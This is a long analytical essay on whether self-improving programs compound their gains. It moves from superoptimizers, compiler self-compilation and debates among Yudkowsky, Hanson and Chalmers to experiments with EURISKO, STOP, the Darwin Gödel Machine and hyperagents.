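The program that introduced the name, which Massalin published in 1987, found a way to compute the sign of a number in four instructions. The result should be 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative one. A programmer would normally write this with two tests and some jumps. The superoptimizer's version has neither, and relies on the carry, a single bit in which the processor notes that an addition or subtraction ran over:

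| Instruction | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| double x, and keep the bit that drops off the top as the carry | carry 0 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| set y to minus the carry | y = 0 | y = 0 | y = −1 |
| subtract the doubled x and the carry from 0; the carry is now 1 if that required borrowing | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| set y to twice y plus the carry | y = 1 | y = 0 | y = −1 |

Few people would think of this, so search can produce code that its designers never programmed into it. But searching takes far more computation as the sequences get longer. If there are 50 possible instructions at each place, there are 6.25 million sequences of four instructions, about 312 million of five, and nearly 100 quadrillion of ten.

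Suppose a superoptimizer made its own code 20% faster and then searched again for the same length of time. Each additional instruction multiplies the searching required by 50, so the speedup would let it reach sequences only about a twentieth of an instruction longer. The feedback factor k from the earlier arithmetic would therefore be tiny unless the superoptimizer found a better way to search.

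Souper is a superoptimizer that works on LLVM's internal form of a program. In 2017, its developers reported that using it as an automatic step in compiling Clang made the finished compiler about 3 megabytes, or 4.4%, smaller. This was a modest one-time gain, and it did not change the quality of the code Clang generates. Developers improved the quality of generated code by reviewing Souper's suggestions and writing some of them into LLVM and Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler by hand. AI systems can now take part in this kind of work.

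Compilers in daily use don't search like this, mainly because programmers won't wait. *Compilers Should Have a Superoptimize Flag* (2025) proposes an optional mode in which the compiler may use very slow methods, up to a time limit. If it finishes in time, it guarantees that it has applied certain optimizations in the best possible way. The case is strongest for programs that run on graphics processors for enormous numbers of hours, where even a slight speedup would justify an hour of compiling. For several important programs of this kind, a few minutes were enough. But the guarantee covers only the optimizations the compiler's designers chose to include, so a program compiled with this guarantee may still be far from the fastest one possible.

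It is hard to say how far automatic optimization can go. A reader commenting on *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* asked how much better compilers could do with ten times the time and resources but hardly any new research. Someone replied that nobody really knows.

### There is always a better optimizer

No optimizer can be perfect, even with unlimited time. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends the result to any behaviour that some programs have and others don't.

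The argument that no optimizer can be perfect is easiest to follow with size instead of speed. Suppose an optimizer always returned the shortest program with the same behaviour. The shortest program that takes no input, prints nothing and never stops is a single instruction that jumps to itself. The optimizer would reduce every program with that behaviour to this instruction, and would never do so with a program that stops. Anyone could then find out whether a program with no input or output stops by optimizing it and checking for that instruction. Turing proved that no general method for this exists, so the perfect optimizer can't exist either.

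It follows that one can always improve on a correct optimizer. Since it isn't perfect, it fails to make some program P as short as possible. Adding a special case that recognizes P and returns its shortest equivalent produces an optimizer that does better on P and equally well on everything else. Computer scientists call this the full employment theorem for compiler writers, because it seems to guarantee that they will always have work.

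A self-improving compiler would therefore never run out of possible improvements, but the theorem doesn't give a method for finding P or its shortest equivalent. Making the optimizer faster wouldn't help, because a faster copy would still fail on P.

A program could go on improving forever in a trivial sense. It could work through all the proofs in some formal system, and whenever it found a proof that a short program does the same as a longer one, it could add the pair to a table to use when optimizing. It would never run out of pairs, and each new one would make it a strictly better optimizer. But hardly any of the pairs would involve a program that anybody runs, so the improvement would be worthless in practice. It also wouldn't compound, because a longer table doesn't make the next pair easier to find.

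In *On Being Sufficiently Smart*, Hague (2009) recalls that he kept seeing people defend slow programming languages by appealing to a hypothetical "sufficiently smart compiler", which he came to regard as a myth used to support arguments. His example is a compiler that finds algorithms whose running time grows with the square of the input size and replaces them with ones whose running time grows in proportion to it. With a thousand items, that could mean a thousand steps instead of a million. Faster versions don't exist for every algorithm, so the compiler would fix some code and leave the rest, and a programmer with a slow program would have to find out which parts it had missed. Hague thought it more transparent to write the better algorithm in the first place.

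### How fast have people improved code quality?

If compilers can't improve their own code quality by recompiling themselves, their designers have to improve it. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed a deliberately gloomy counterpart to Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of chips doubles every 18 to 24 months. Proebsting's law says that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He assumed that optimization makes a program about four times as fast and that research had been going on for about 36 years. A fourfold speedup is two doublings, so each took 18 years.

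Proebsting also suggested checking the ratio of four by compiling programs with and without optimization and comparing their speeds. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, did this with the SPEC95 benchmarks, a standard set of test programs, on a workstation with an Alpha processor. He took the optimized results from the manufacturer, assuming it had every reason to choose the best settings, and measured the unoptimized ones himself. On average, optimization made eight everyday programs 3.3 times as fast and nine scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. The ratios for the scientific programs ranged from 3.5 to 17.3.

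Counting from 1955, Scott calculated an improvement of about 2.8% a year for the everyday programs and 4.9% for the scientific ones. He compared these gains with roughly 60% a year from better hardware.

The experiment has three weaknesses. Even with optimization switched off, the manufacturer's C compiler did some simple clean-up and used a fairly sophisticated method of choosing instructions, so 3.3 probably understates what compiler research has achieved. For the scientific programs, Scott measured the unoptimized speed with a different compiler, GNU Fortran, so the 8.1 includes any difference in quality between the two compilers. The most serious weakness for the present question is that a single comparison at the end of 45 years gives only an average rate. The ratio would be the same if progress had been rapid at first and then nearly stopped.

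A better test is to compile the same source code with an old and a new compiler. The blog post *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), which shares its title with Scott's paper, compares LLVM 2.7, from 2010, with LLVM 11, from 2020, on a library of about 8,500 lines for processing 3D models. Under one common optimization setting, ten of twelve algorithms took less time with the new compiler, by up to 26%, and two took slightly more. The geometric mean of the twelve running times fell by about 11%, which is a 13% increase in speed.

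| Measurement | What it compares | Gain in speed | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's estimate | with and without optimization, 36 years of research | 4 times as fast | 18 |
| Scott, everyday programs | with and without optimization, 45 years | 3.3 times as fast | about 26 |
| Scott, scientific programs | with and without optimization, 45 years | 8.1 times as fast | about 15 |
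| LLVM 2.7 and LLVM 11 | old and new compiler, about 10 years apart | 13% faster | about 60 |

The LLVM comparison took only an evening, and its author warns against reading too much into the results. The library's developer had also already tuned the code by hand, which left the compiler less to improve. Still, the comparison suggests that progress in code quality has slowed, which would fit Hanson's point that the easiest ideas come first.

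The new compiler also took more than twice as long to compile the library, 1.35 seconds against 0.62. Under Markstein's rule, an optimization must speed up the compiler itself enough to make up for the compile time it adds. Together, ten years of changes to LLVM fall far short of that, although some of the extra time may have nothing to do with optimization.

Benchmarks may not settle the matter either. *Peak memory transfer rate is best SPECint performance predictor* concludes that compiling the SPEC programs with standard settings, the usual way of tracking GCC's code quality, is no longer useful after 25 years. One reader of *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* objected to Proebsting's law on other grounds. He wanted to compare the code a compiler emits with the fastest code that would meet the program's requirements, which would show how much faster the code could be, but nobody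 knows what the fastest code is for all but very short pieces of code.

Slow progress in compiler optimization can still be worth the effort. *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome* estimates that only a few thousand people actively work on it, while nearly everyone benefits from the results.

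## Does a better designer escape the compiler's limit?

The developers who turned LLVM 2.7 into LLVM 11 could change the code it emits because they knew what a compiler is for. A compiler working on its own source can't make such changes, since the source doesn't record that purpose.

The main reply to the compiler argument is that a program that understood the purpose of its own parts could replace a method with a better one, including its method of designing things. Its next attempt would then start from a better designer, not just a faster copy of the same one. On this view, the argument's conclusion holds for optimizers that preserve a program's behaviour, but not for all self-improvement.

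### A faster memory and a better one

Yudkowsky gave an early version of this reply in September 1998, when Hanson asked what his forecast was based on, if not a comparison with other kinds of growth. He replied that when evolution improves humans, B optimizes A, but a self-improving AI would be C optimizing C, which he expected to follow a very different course. He guessed that the AI would need to learn to work in new domains, and that the key ability for this was "architecture". He admitted that he wasn't certain. He based the forecast mainly on having designed the AI and being able to explain how he thought it would work, which is weak support because nobody had built it.

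The notation also doesn't distinguish his AI from GCC, since a compiler that compiles itself is "C optimizing C" too. The whole difference must come from what C can change.

By 2008 he had a more precise account based on insight and recursion. He used "insight" for abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search, and "recursion" for cases where the product of the work changes the thing doing the work. An AI that writes a chess program stays as it was. But if it designs a better way to store and retrieve memories, it can apply that design to its own memory.

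Suppose this AI files every problem it has solved under the words in it. An optimizing compiler might make the look-up twice as fast, but the AI would still recall the same problems.

Suppose the AI files problems by their structure instead. Given a question about water in a network of pipes, it recalls an electrical circuit it once analysed, because similar equations describe both. It can now solve problems it couldn't solve before, possibly including how to improve its memory again. A compiler couldn't make this design change, because the same query now returns different memories.

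One reader, a professional programmer, asked how the AI would know that a new memory algorithm was better. It might store more but retrieve less reliably, or give better answers more slowly. He also wondered whether the example was just the optimizing compiler again, with quicker database access. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would have beliefs about which tasks its memory helps with and what those tasks are worth, so it could judge the trade-offs. An AI without that knowledge would depend mostly on its programmers for improvements. The reply therefore applies only to a program that already understands itself quite well, and Yudkowsky didn't show how hard such a program is to build.

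Nor did he think recursion guaranteed anything. It could also lead to almost no progress, he wrote, as in the compiler's case.

### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gave the most careful version of this reply, turning Good's idea of machines that design better machines into an argument with explicit premises. The relevant part is roughly as follows.

1. People will create a system more intelligent than themselves.
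2. A system that is more intelligent than its designer can create a system more intelligent than any its designer could have created, by at least a similar margin.
3. Enough of these steps lead to superintelligence, which is as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He adds the qualification "absent defeaters" because a disaster or a decision to stop could interrupt the process. The second premise depends on the proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence.

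Suppose people score 100 for intelligence and the best system they can design scores 110. That system is 10% more intelligent, so according to the thesis it is also a 10% better designer, and the best system it can design scores 121. The next scores 133. After 49 generations the score has passed 10,000, a hundred times the human level.

Chalmers also considers what happens if a 10% increase leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The scores are then 110, 115.5 and 118.4, and they never reach 122. He thinks such diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to his conclusion.

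In the first series the gains are 10, 11 and 12.1 points, so the feedback factor k is 1.1. In the second, k is a little over 0.5. The proportionality thesis therefore only restates the claim that k exceeds 1, so it can't be a reason to believe that claim and needs evidence of its own.

In Chalmers's formal version, the compiler fails the first of two requirements. For any ability G, G′(x) is the highest level of G that system x can give to something it creates. Chalmers requires that G′(x) is greater than G(x) for the first designer, and that G′ then rises at least in proportion to G in the systems that follow. If G is code quality, a compiler that compiles its own source produces a copy with exactly the same code quality, so G′ equals G and the process ends.

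The compiler's limit therefore doesn't apply to a designer that can make something better than itself, but the analogy doesn't show whether that designer's gains would grow or shrink.

### The evidence for proportionality

Chalmers's main evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average human. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average human designed nothing of importance. He infers that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to an increase of well over 10% in the next generation.

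But Turing's computer couldn't design a better computer, let alone a better designer than Turing. The comparison ranks designers by what they made, whereas the thesis requires what a designer makes to be a better designer than its maker. The comparison also assumes a scale on which Turing was only slightly above average.

Chalmers acknowledges that the choice of scale is a difficulty. If his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. For example, the logarithms of the scores 100, 110 and 121 are 2, 2.041 and 2.083. On this scale the same machines improve by 2.07% and then by 2.03%, so the returns diminish. Chalmers restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence, but that sense is not much help with machines far beyond any human. The growth models behind r, the returns to research, avoid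 some of this difficulty because they can measure software by the computing it saves.

Chalmers has a better answer to the worry that a designer will get stuck. A process that makes only small changes can reach a point where every small change makes things worse, even though much better designs exist. He points out that a designer can also see a promising design very different from the current one and leap to it. This is a good reason to think an intelligent designer gets past some dead ends that stop a compiler, but it doesn't follow that each leap makes the next one easier.

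Yudkowsky looked for evidence in evolution. He argued that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on the human line, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, but they can do far more than a chimpanzee's. He concluded that improving brains had not met diminishing returns, at least up to the human level.

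Readers raised two doubts about this. The improvement may have come largely from more brain tissue rather than better design. Conditions may also have favoured intelligence only for a while, in which case humans see a steady rise because only a species with such a rise in its history could observe it. Chalmers discusses a similar selection effect, raised by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in his second paper titled *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries. Partly because of this effect, he gives his own argument from evolution a secondary role. Even without these doubts, evolution's record would show only how hard the improvements were up to the human level. The improver, natural selection, stayed much the same throughout, so the record doesn't measure k.

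Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that paper correctly notes that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis only briefly. It also points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. This example concerns hardware rather than designers, and the size of the shortfall again depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Still, intelligence grew far less than the hardware did, and people who expect proportional returns from better designers should explain why designers would be different.

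A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody that relies on the same assumption. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Chalmers answers that it is far from clear that anyone can train a superteacher, or that the pupils of a teacher who is 10% better will themselves teach 10% better. The limits of the human brain may also cause diminishing returns. These are sensible answers, and they show that the argument's form alone doesn't establish its conclusion, which depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next in the particular field.

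Chalmers also replied to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers's definitions rule out such a series by requiring every step to exceed a fixed minimum, but they don't establish that machines capable of such steps will exist. He conceded that he had no knockdown argument for superintelligence, thought the matter might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it. Three years after Chalmers's original paper, Yudkowsky still called the returns on this kind of reinvestment "An Open Problem" in the title of his closing section.

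### Is a faster designer a better one?

So far in the reply, speed and quality of design have been treated as separate. Chalmers assumes that a system which merely runs faster isn't more intelligent. Computer scientist John Storrs Hall also tries to keep the two apart in *Self-improving AI* (2007), but with difficulty. He imagines a human-level AI running on hardware a thousand times as fast, which he expected after ten years of progress in chips. (That takes a doubling every year, faster than the usual version of Moore's law.) It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall finds it hard not to regard such a mind as strictly more powerful than a human one.

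One reason is that a faster designer can test more designs. Suppose a designer generates random designs whose quality follows a bell curve, and keeps the best. The best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a hundred times the speed, the designer can try 10,000 in the same time, and the best will on average be about 3.9 above. Another hundredfold increase raises this to about 4.9, so more speed still improves quality, but each hundredfold increase adds less than the one before.

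Knowledge can help a designer far more than speed. A machine with ten parts, each available in ten versions, can be built in ten billion ways. A designer who knows that the parts don't affect one another can test the versions of each part separately, which takes 100 tests. A designer who lacks that knowledge and tries every combination would need a hundred times as long, even working a million times as fast.

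The two can also reinforce each other. A designer with spare time may run experiments that show which parts interact, which gives it a better method from then on. Unlike an ordinary compiler, a designer that never runs out of things to try can turn extra time into a better method, provided that its tests speed up along with it. If a test means growing a crop or waiting for a factory to make a chip, thinking faster won't bring the result sooner.

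In *Can intelligence explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks what an intelligence explosion could mean. Chalmers agrees with Hutter that speed and intelligence are hard to separate. He asks readers to imagine a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He proposes distinguishing faster running from better algorithms as well as possible, then stipulating which counts as intelligence.

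### Tools, writing and institutions

In 2008, Hanson raised a different objection, asking why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the architecture of a mind. He argued that many important innovations widen the range of things people can deliberately change, and that each addition creates new ways to improve everything else. Writing, for example, lets people revise an argument too long to hold in their heads. The founders of a company can redesign how its members work together, and some of those members may design better companies. Hanson added, much as he had in 1998, that such innovations had very rarely raised the rate of growth.

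Yudkowsky answered that the human brain did the designing in all these cases and stayed essentially the same. He argued that people overlook the brain's contribution because they never see it vary. Comparison with chimpanzees makes it visible, he said, because they could not benefit from advice to test their ideas by experiment. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be changing the designer, which has stayed essentially the same throughout human history.

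He compared this to a $100 bond that pays $10 a year. After ten years, an owner who spends the interest has received $100, while one who reinvests it at the same rate has gained $159. But the comparison fits Hanson's view equally well, since economies have reinvested their output for centuries without any redesign of the human brain.

Hanson replied that almost any new thing can be described as unprecedented or as another case of something familiar, so the question is which description is more useful. Yudkowsky objected to descriptions too coarse to mention the new feedback loop, because nobody can use them to predict what the loop will do. He is right, but a finer description only establishes that the loop exists. Self-compilation changes the improver and brings a single gain, while culture kept growing with brains unchanged. Whether a change affects the improver is therefore a poor guide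 to how much further improvement it brings.

Yudkowsky could believe that the economy's doubling time would fall to something like seven years if drugs that each added 5 IQ points came into use. He expected far more from an AI that could redesign itself completely, but that was a judgement about the strength of the feedback, which Hanson was questioning.

### People and machines as one designer

Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, goes further than Hanson on the same side and says that the explosion began millions of years ago with the growth of brains. He argues that it can be under way even if individual humans aren't getting more intelligent, because a network of people and machines designs today's machines, and that network is improving. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Machines already compile, reorganize and test code and find errors in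 it, and they are gradually taking over more of the work.

On this view, the compiler argument covers too small a system. The compiler keeps improving as part of a larger system, in which people use it to write its next version.

Tyler also regards companies as self-improving systems. Human brains are their hardest components to upgrade, but automation can replace them one at a time. Meanwhile, a company can use people wherever they are still better than machines, which an all-machine system can't do. He therefore expects the dominant self-improving systems to grow out of existing companies or governments, and names Google and the US National Security Agency among the candidates.

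The usual answer, which Tyler got about refactoring tools, is that humans were writing each new piece. That answer is somewhat weaker now that AI systems write code. A better one is that gradual automation can have sudden effects. If the tasks left to people limit the speed, cutting their share from 10% to 1% raises the limit from ten times the human pace to a hundred times. Because the last few tasks matter most, Tyler could be right that machines take over programming in thousands of small steps but wrong that nothing sudden will result.

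### The "bootstrap fallacy"

Many AI researchers doubted that any of this would work, because they had seen many attempts fail. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began, listed self-improvement as a topic. Half a century later, every system that was supposed to learn and improve itself had stopped improving. The systems that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and the more general ones gained new knowledge only when someone programmed it in. Sceptics called the hope for an unboundedly self-improving machine the bootstrap fallacy.

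Hall accepts that this is true of many particular machines and asks whether it is true of all possible ones. He uses "universality" to mean a level of ability at which a system can improve itself without limit. A system doesn't show that it has reached this level by building its equal. If humans create an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI can presumably create another, but perhaps neither the humans nor the AI can create anything more intelligent. A compiler that builds an exact copy of itself is in the same position.

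He then considers the case against universality. Animals learn, but chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, and perhaps humans have a ceiling too. A more theoretical argument is that a system must favour some kinds of explanation over others to learn quickly, and the more strongly it does so, the less it can learn outside its speciality. Any learner fast enough to be useful would then be too narrow to be universal.

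Hall considers the scientific community the strongest reply. Single scientists have limited memories and lifespans, and they can become too attached to their ideas to consider others. But scientists with different habits of thought can try other approaches, and the community eventually finds one that fits. He sees no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines, so he concludes that universality is possible and that at least one example already exists.

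His conclusion is less dramatic than Yudkowsky's. He thought unlimited feedback would require a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than people imagined. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That prediction has held up poorly, since programming was among the first skilled jobs that AI systems took on.

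The argument from science is a good answer to the claim that self-improvement must hit a ceiling, but it is much weaker as evidence of compounding, because progress can continue without limit and still keep slowing down. Hall points to the exponential growth of science and technology, but the number of scientists grew as well. That history therefore can't show how fast a community of fixed size would progress if only its own discoveries could speed it up.

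## Have programs that rewrite their own methods kept improving?

A program that rewrites its own methods is easier to study than the scientific community, because researchers can save a copy before it changes. They can then run the old and new versions on the same job and see what the changes achieved.

### How to compare two improvers

In self-improvement, the program that makes changes (the improver) is also the program being changed (the target), which makes a rising score hard to interpret. If the score rises for fifty rounds, the improver may have become better at making changes, or it may have stayed as good as it was and had fifty tries.

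To test whether a new improver is better than the old one or only faster, researchers can give both the same amount of computing and identical copies of a target that neither has worked on. Suppose the old improver makes the target 10% faster in an hour and would find nothing more however long it ran. The new one is better if it makes the target 15% faster. If it reaches the same 10% in half an hour and then finds nothing more, it is only faster, like a compiler that has compiled itself.

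The target has to be new because an improver could otherwise reuse changes it had already found. Both improvers need equal computing because one that gets more tries will usually find more. It also helps to let both run until they stop, because a deadline can make a faster search look like a better one.

One comparison between an old and a new improver can't show whether the gains compound. For that, researchers have to repeat the test over several generations. In these invented numbers, each entry is the gain an improver achieves on a fresh target:

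| Improver | Fading | Steady | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| First successor | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Second successor | 17.5% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Third successor | 18.8% | 25% | 33.8% |

The feedback factor k is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the three columns. The columns have the same values in the first two rows, so a test needs at least two successors to distinguish them.

### Rules that changed rules

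EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat of Stanford University developed from 1976, could rewrite the rules it used to make discoveries. Lenat built it because his earlier program, AM, had stalled. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for combining and modifying them. It rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers. But *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that after AM's first 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even.

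Lenat thought AM's heuristics suited sets but not the arithmetic it had moved on to. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) adds another reason. AM worked by making small changes to pieces of Lisp code. When a concept's definition took only a couple of lines, a small change often produced another meaningful concept. Once definitions had grown to half a page, a small change mostly produced nonsense.

In EURISKO, heuristics had the same form as any other concept, so heuristics could work on heuristics. One of them was that a rule with many successes is worth generalizing. EURISKO applied this to a heuristic called H12 and replaced an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version was flagged as relevant much more often but never turned out to be, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake and tried them out. One that survived prohibited replacing AND with OR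 in a heuristic's conditions.

Getting this to work took Lenat about six years. When he first let heuristics modify each other, the results were repeatedly terrible, because each heuristic consisted of two large chunks of code that were easy to break. He gradually divided them into many small labelled parts, cutting the average part from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce useful heuristics again. So a person had to find a way of writing the rules that made improvement likely before EURISKO could improve them.

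EURISKO's best-known success came in 1981, when Lenat entered it in the national championship of Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. He typed in 146 concepts from the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. According to Johnson, EURISKO took some 10,000 battles to arrive at the winning fleet. This fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It beat the other players, who mostly entered fleets of about twenty ships with one huge gun each.

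Lenat went through the results about every twelve hours, removing rules he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited the victory about 60% to himself and 40% to the program, and thought neither could have won alone. The victory is therefore little evidence of how far EURISKO would have got without him.

The 1982 championship came closer to testing EURISKO on a new problem. The organizers changed the rules and announced the final version only a week or so beforehand. Lenat told Johnson that in the first year this would have been too little time for the program to find a winning design. But EURISKO had kept some general heuristics from 1981, including a rule to go almost to an extreme. It used this rule to quickly design a ship with practically no defences, which had an important role in the new fleet, and EURISKO won again.

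This suggests that a year of work had made EURISKO faster at designing fleets. It is unclear whether it could also design better ones, because nobody gave the 1981 starting version the new rules and let it run for longer. Lenat, who was still part of the team, had also gained a year's experience of the game.

EURISKO did less well on older subjects. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, 11 of which were valuable new heuristics. None of them was a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that people had already searched these fields too thoroughly.

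It also tried to improve its own code. It found that one test for equality was faster than another and substituted the faster one in various places, much as an optimizing compiler might. Most of these substitutions caused bugs, but a few helped. Its changes to the code that controlled its main loop always caused bugs, so that loop stayed as Lenat had written it while the heuristics around it changed.

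Lenat reports hours of computing and numbers of discoveries but doesn't show discoveries over time, so it's hard to say when the gains began to fade. In 1983 he still thought the program was working. But he warned that EURISKO would eventually thrash about unless it kept inventing new kinds of labelled parts for its rules, and that it had needed about one for every seven new heuristics. AM had the same problem. As the program's ideas become more complicated, the language it uses to express them no longer suits them.

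After EURISKO, Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a computer common-sense knowledge piece by piece. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay objected that Lenat had his own theory of why EURISKO slowed down, which Lenat gave as his reason for starting Cyc. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was a waste of Lenat's time. In his view, EURISKO stalled because it lacked insight. Its changes were either blind or produced by simple rules, so they didn't lead to enough further changes.

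Both men's later views suggest that EURISKO had too little knowledge about what it was changing, although the two men disagreed about the remedy. For decades, outsiders couldn't run the program to check any explanation. According to the forum LessWrong, its code and technical specifications remained unreleased until Lenat's death in 2023.

### A language model as the source of ideas

Large language models, which learn to write text and code from a huge collection of human writing, can supply some of the knowledge that EURISKO lacked. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) used a language model in a program that improves other programs, then ran that program on its own source code.

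Their first improver took a program and a way to score it, prompted GPT-4 for several better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own source code to improve. They scored each new improver by having it work on a puzzle-solving program and measuring how well the resulting solver did. Each round's output became the improver for the next round.

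The puzzle is a hard problem called learning parity with noise. The solver sees ten-bit strings, each with a label showing whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Some of the labels are wrong. The solver has to predict the correct labels of new strings. Guessing would be right about half the time.

Every improver started from the same weak solver, so a higher score meant a better improver, not a solver that had been through more rounds. The researchers also tested the improvers on new puzzles of the same kind. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first one to three rounds, though a single run could get worse. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the improvers got worse. So letting a program rewrite its own method isn't enough to improve it if whatever proposes the changes isn't good at proposing them.

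Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, which had been through four rounds, and compared it with the original on five new tasks. Neither improver received any further changes. The table gives the score of the program they worked on:

| Task | Before | After the original improver | After the self-improved one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string-manipulation problem | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
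| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a list of logical conditions | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The self-improved version did better on every task, by 1.5 to 54 percentage points. This is good evidence that an improver can get better by working on itself. The new version kept its three best solutions, alternated between refining them and trying something different, and stopped after three attempts without progress. But limits on calls to the model don't ensure that both improvers used the same amount of computing, so part of the advantage may come from using more of the allowance.

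The experiment is much weaker evidence of compounding. On the new tasks, the researchers compared the original with only one improver, which they had picked because it did well. They also ran only a few rounds on the parity puzzle, too few to show much about how the gains change over successive rounds.

GPT-4 never changed, so Zelikman and colleagues don't consider this full recursive self-improvement. Many of the methods it proposed, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, were standard search techniques. It also proposed some ways of organizing calls to a model that researchers didn't publish until after its training data ended. Still, an unchanged model probably has a limited supply of good ideas about how to search, and the gains should fade as the improver uses them up. People supplied the model, the first improver, the tasks and the scoring, and they chose the wording of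 the first request to the model after trying several.

### Eighty rounds of coding agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran a similar process for much longer. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and then tests it.

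It begins with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent examines its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. If the modified agent runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to an archive alongside its parent. In later rounds, the system can pick any agent in the archive as the next parent, but it favours those with high scores and few offspring.

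The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which involve repairing and extending real Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

To test whether self-improvement mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version that still built up an archive of better agents but had the first agent make every change. Its scores rose in the early rounds, and then the gains quickly tapered off, while the full system kept finding improvements. This comparison is stronger evidence that self-improvement mattered than the rise to 50% alone, since a fixed improver also gets 80 tries. The later agents were apparently better at producing successors.

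The archive also mattered because it let the system continue from weaker agents instead of discarding them. When the researchers kept only the latest working agent, one bad change made further progress harder. In the full SWE-bench run, the line leading to the best agent included drops in score at rounds 4 and 56.

The comparison doesn't fully distinguish a better improver from one that uses more computing. Some agents learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best one. If they did the same when modifying themselves, each round may have used more computing than a round with the first agent.

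Much of the gain also came from catching up with known designs. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the first agent simple, and its editing tool could view or replace only whole files. Later agents could view particular lines and replace short pieces of text, which makes it easier to edit code without breaking it. A better editing tool helps in every later round, but an agent can invent it only once. The final SWE-bench agent performed about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent with checked results, but worse than the leading closed-source agents.

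The experiment also relies on the assumption that a better coder is better at modifying itself. This is plausible for SWE-bench, where the agent edits existing projects, but less so for Polyglot, where it mostly writes a solution in a single file. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points more than the first agent.

The language models and the rules for choosing parents and testing agents stayed the same throughout each run. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees.

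### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents couldn't change the procedure for deciding what to improve. People had written it specifically for coding, and it turned an agent's test results into an instruction for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which modifies the whole program, including itself.

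The extra freedom brought no visible advantage on coding. Over 80 rounds, the hyperagents' score on 50 Polyglot tasks rose from 14% to 34%, while the earlier system's rose from 14% to 38%. But the hyperagents improved without an improvement procedure designed for coding.

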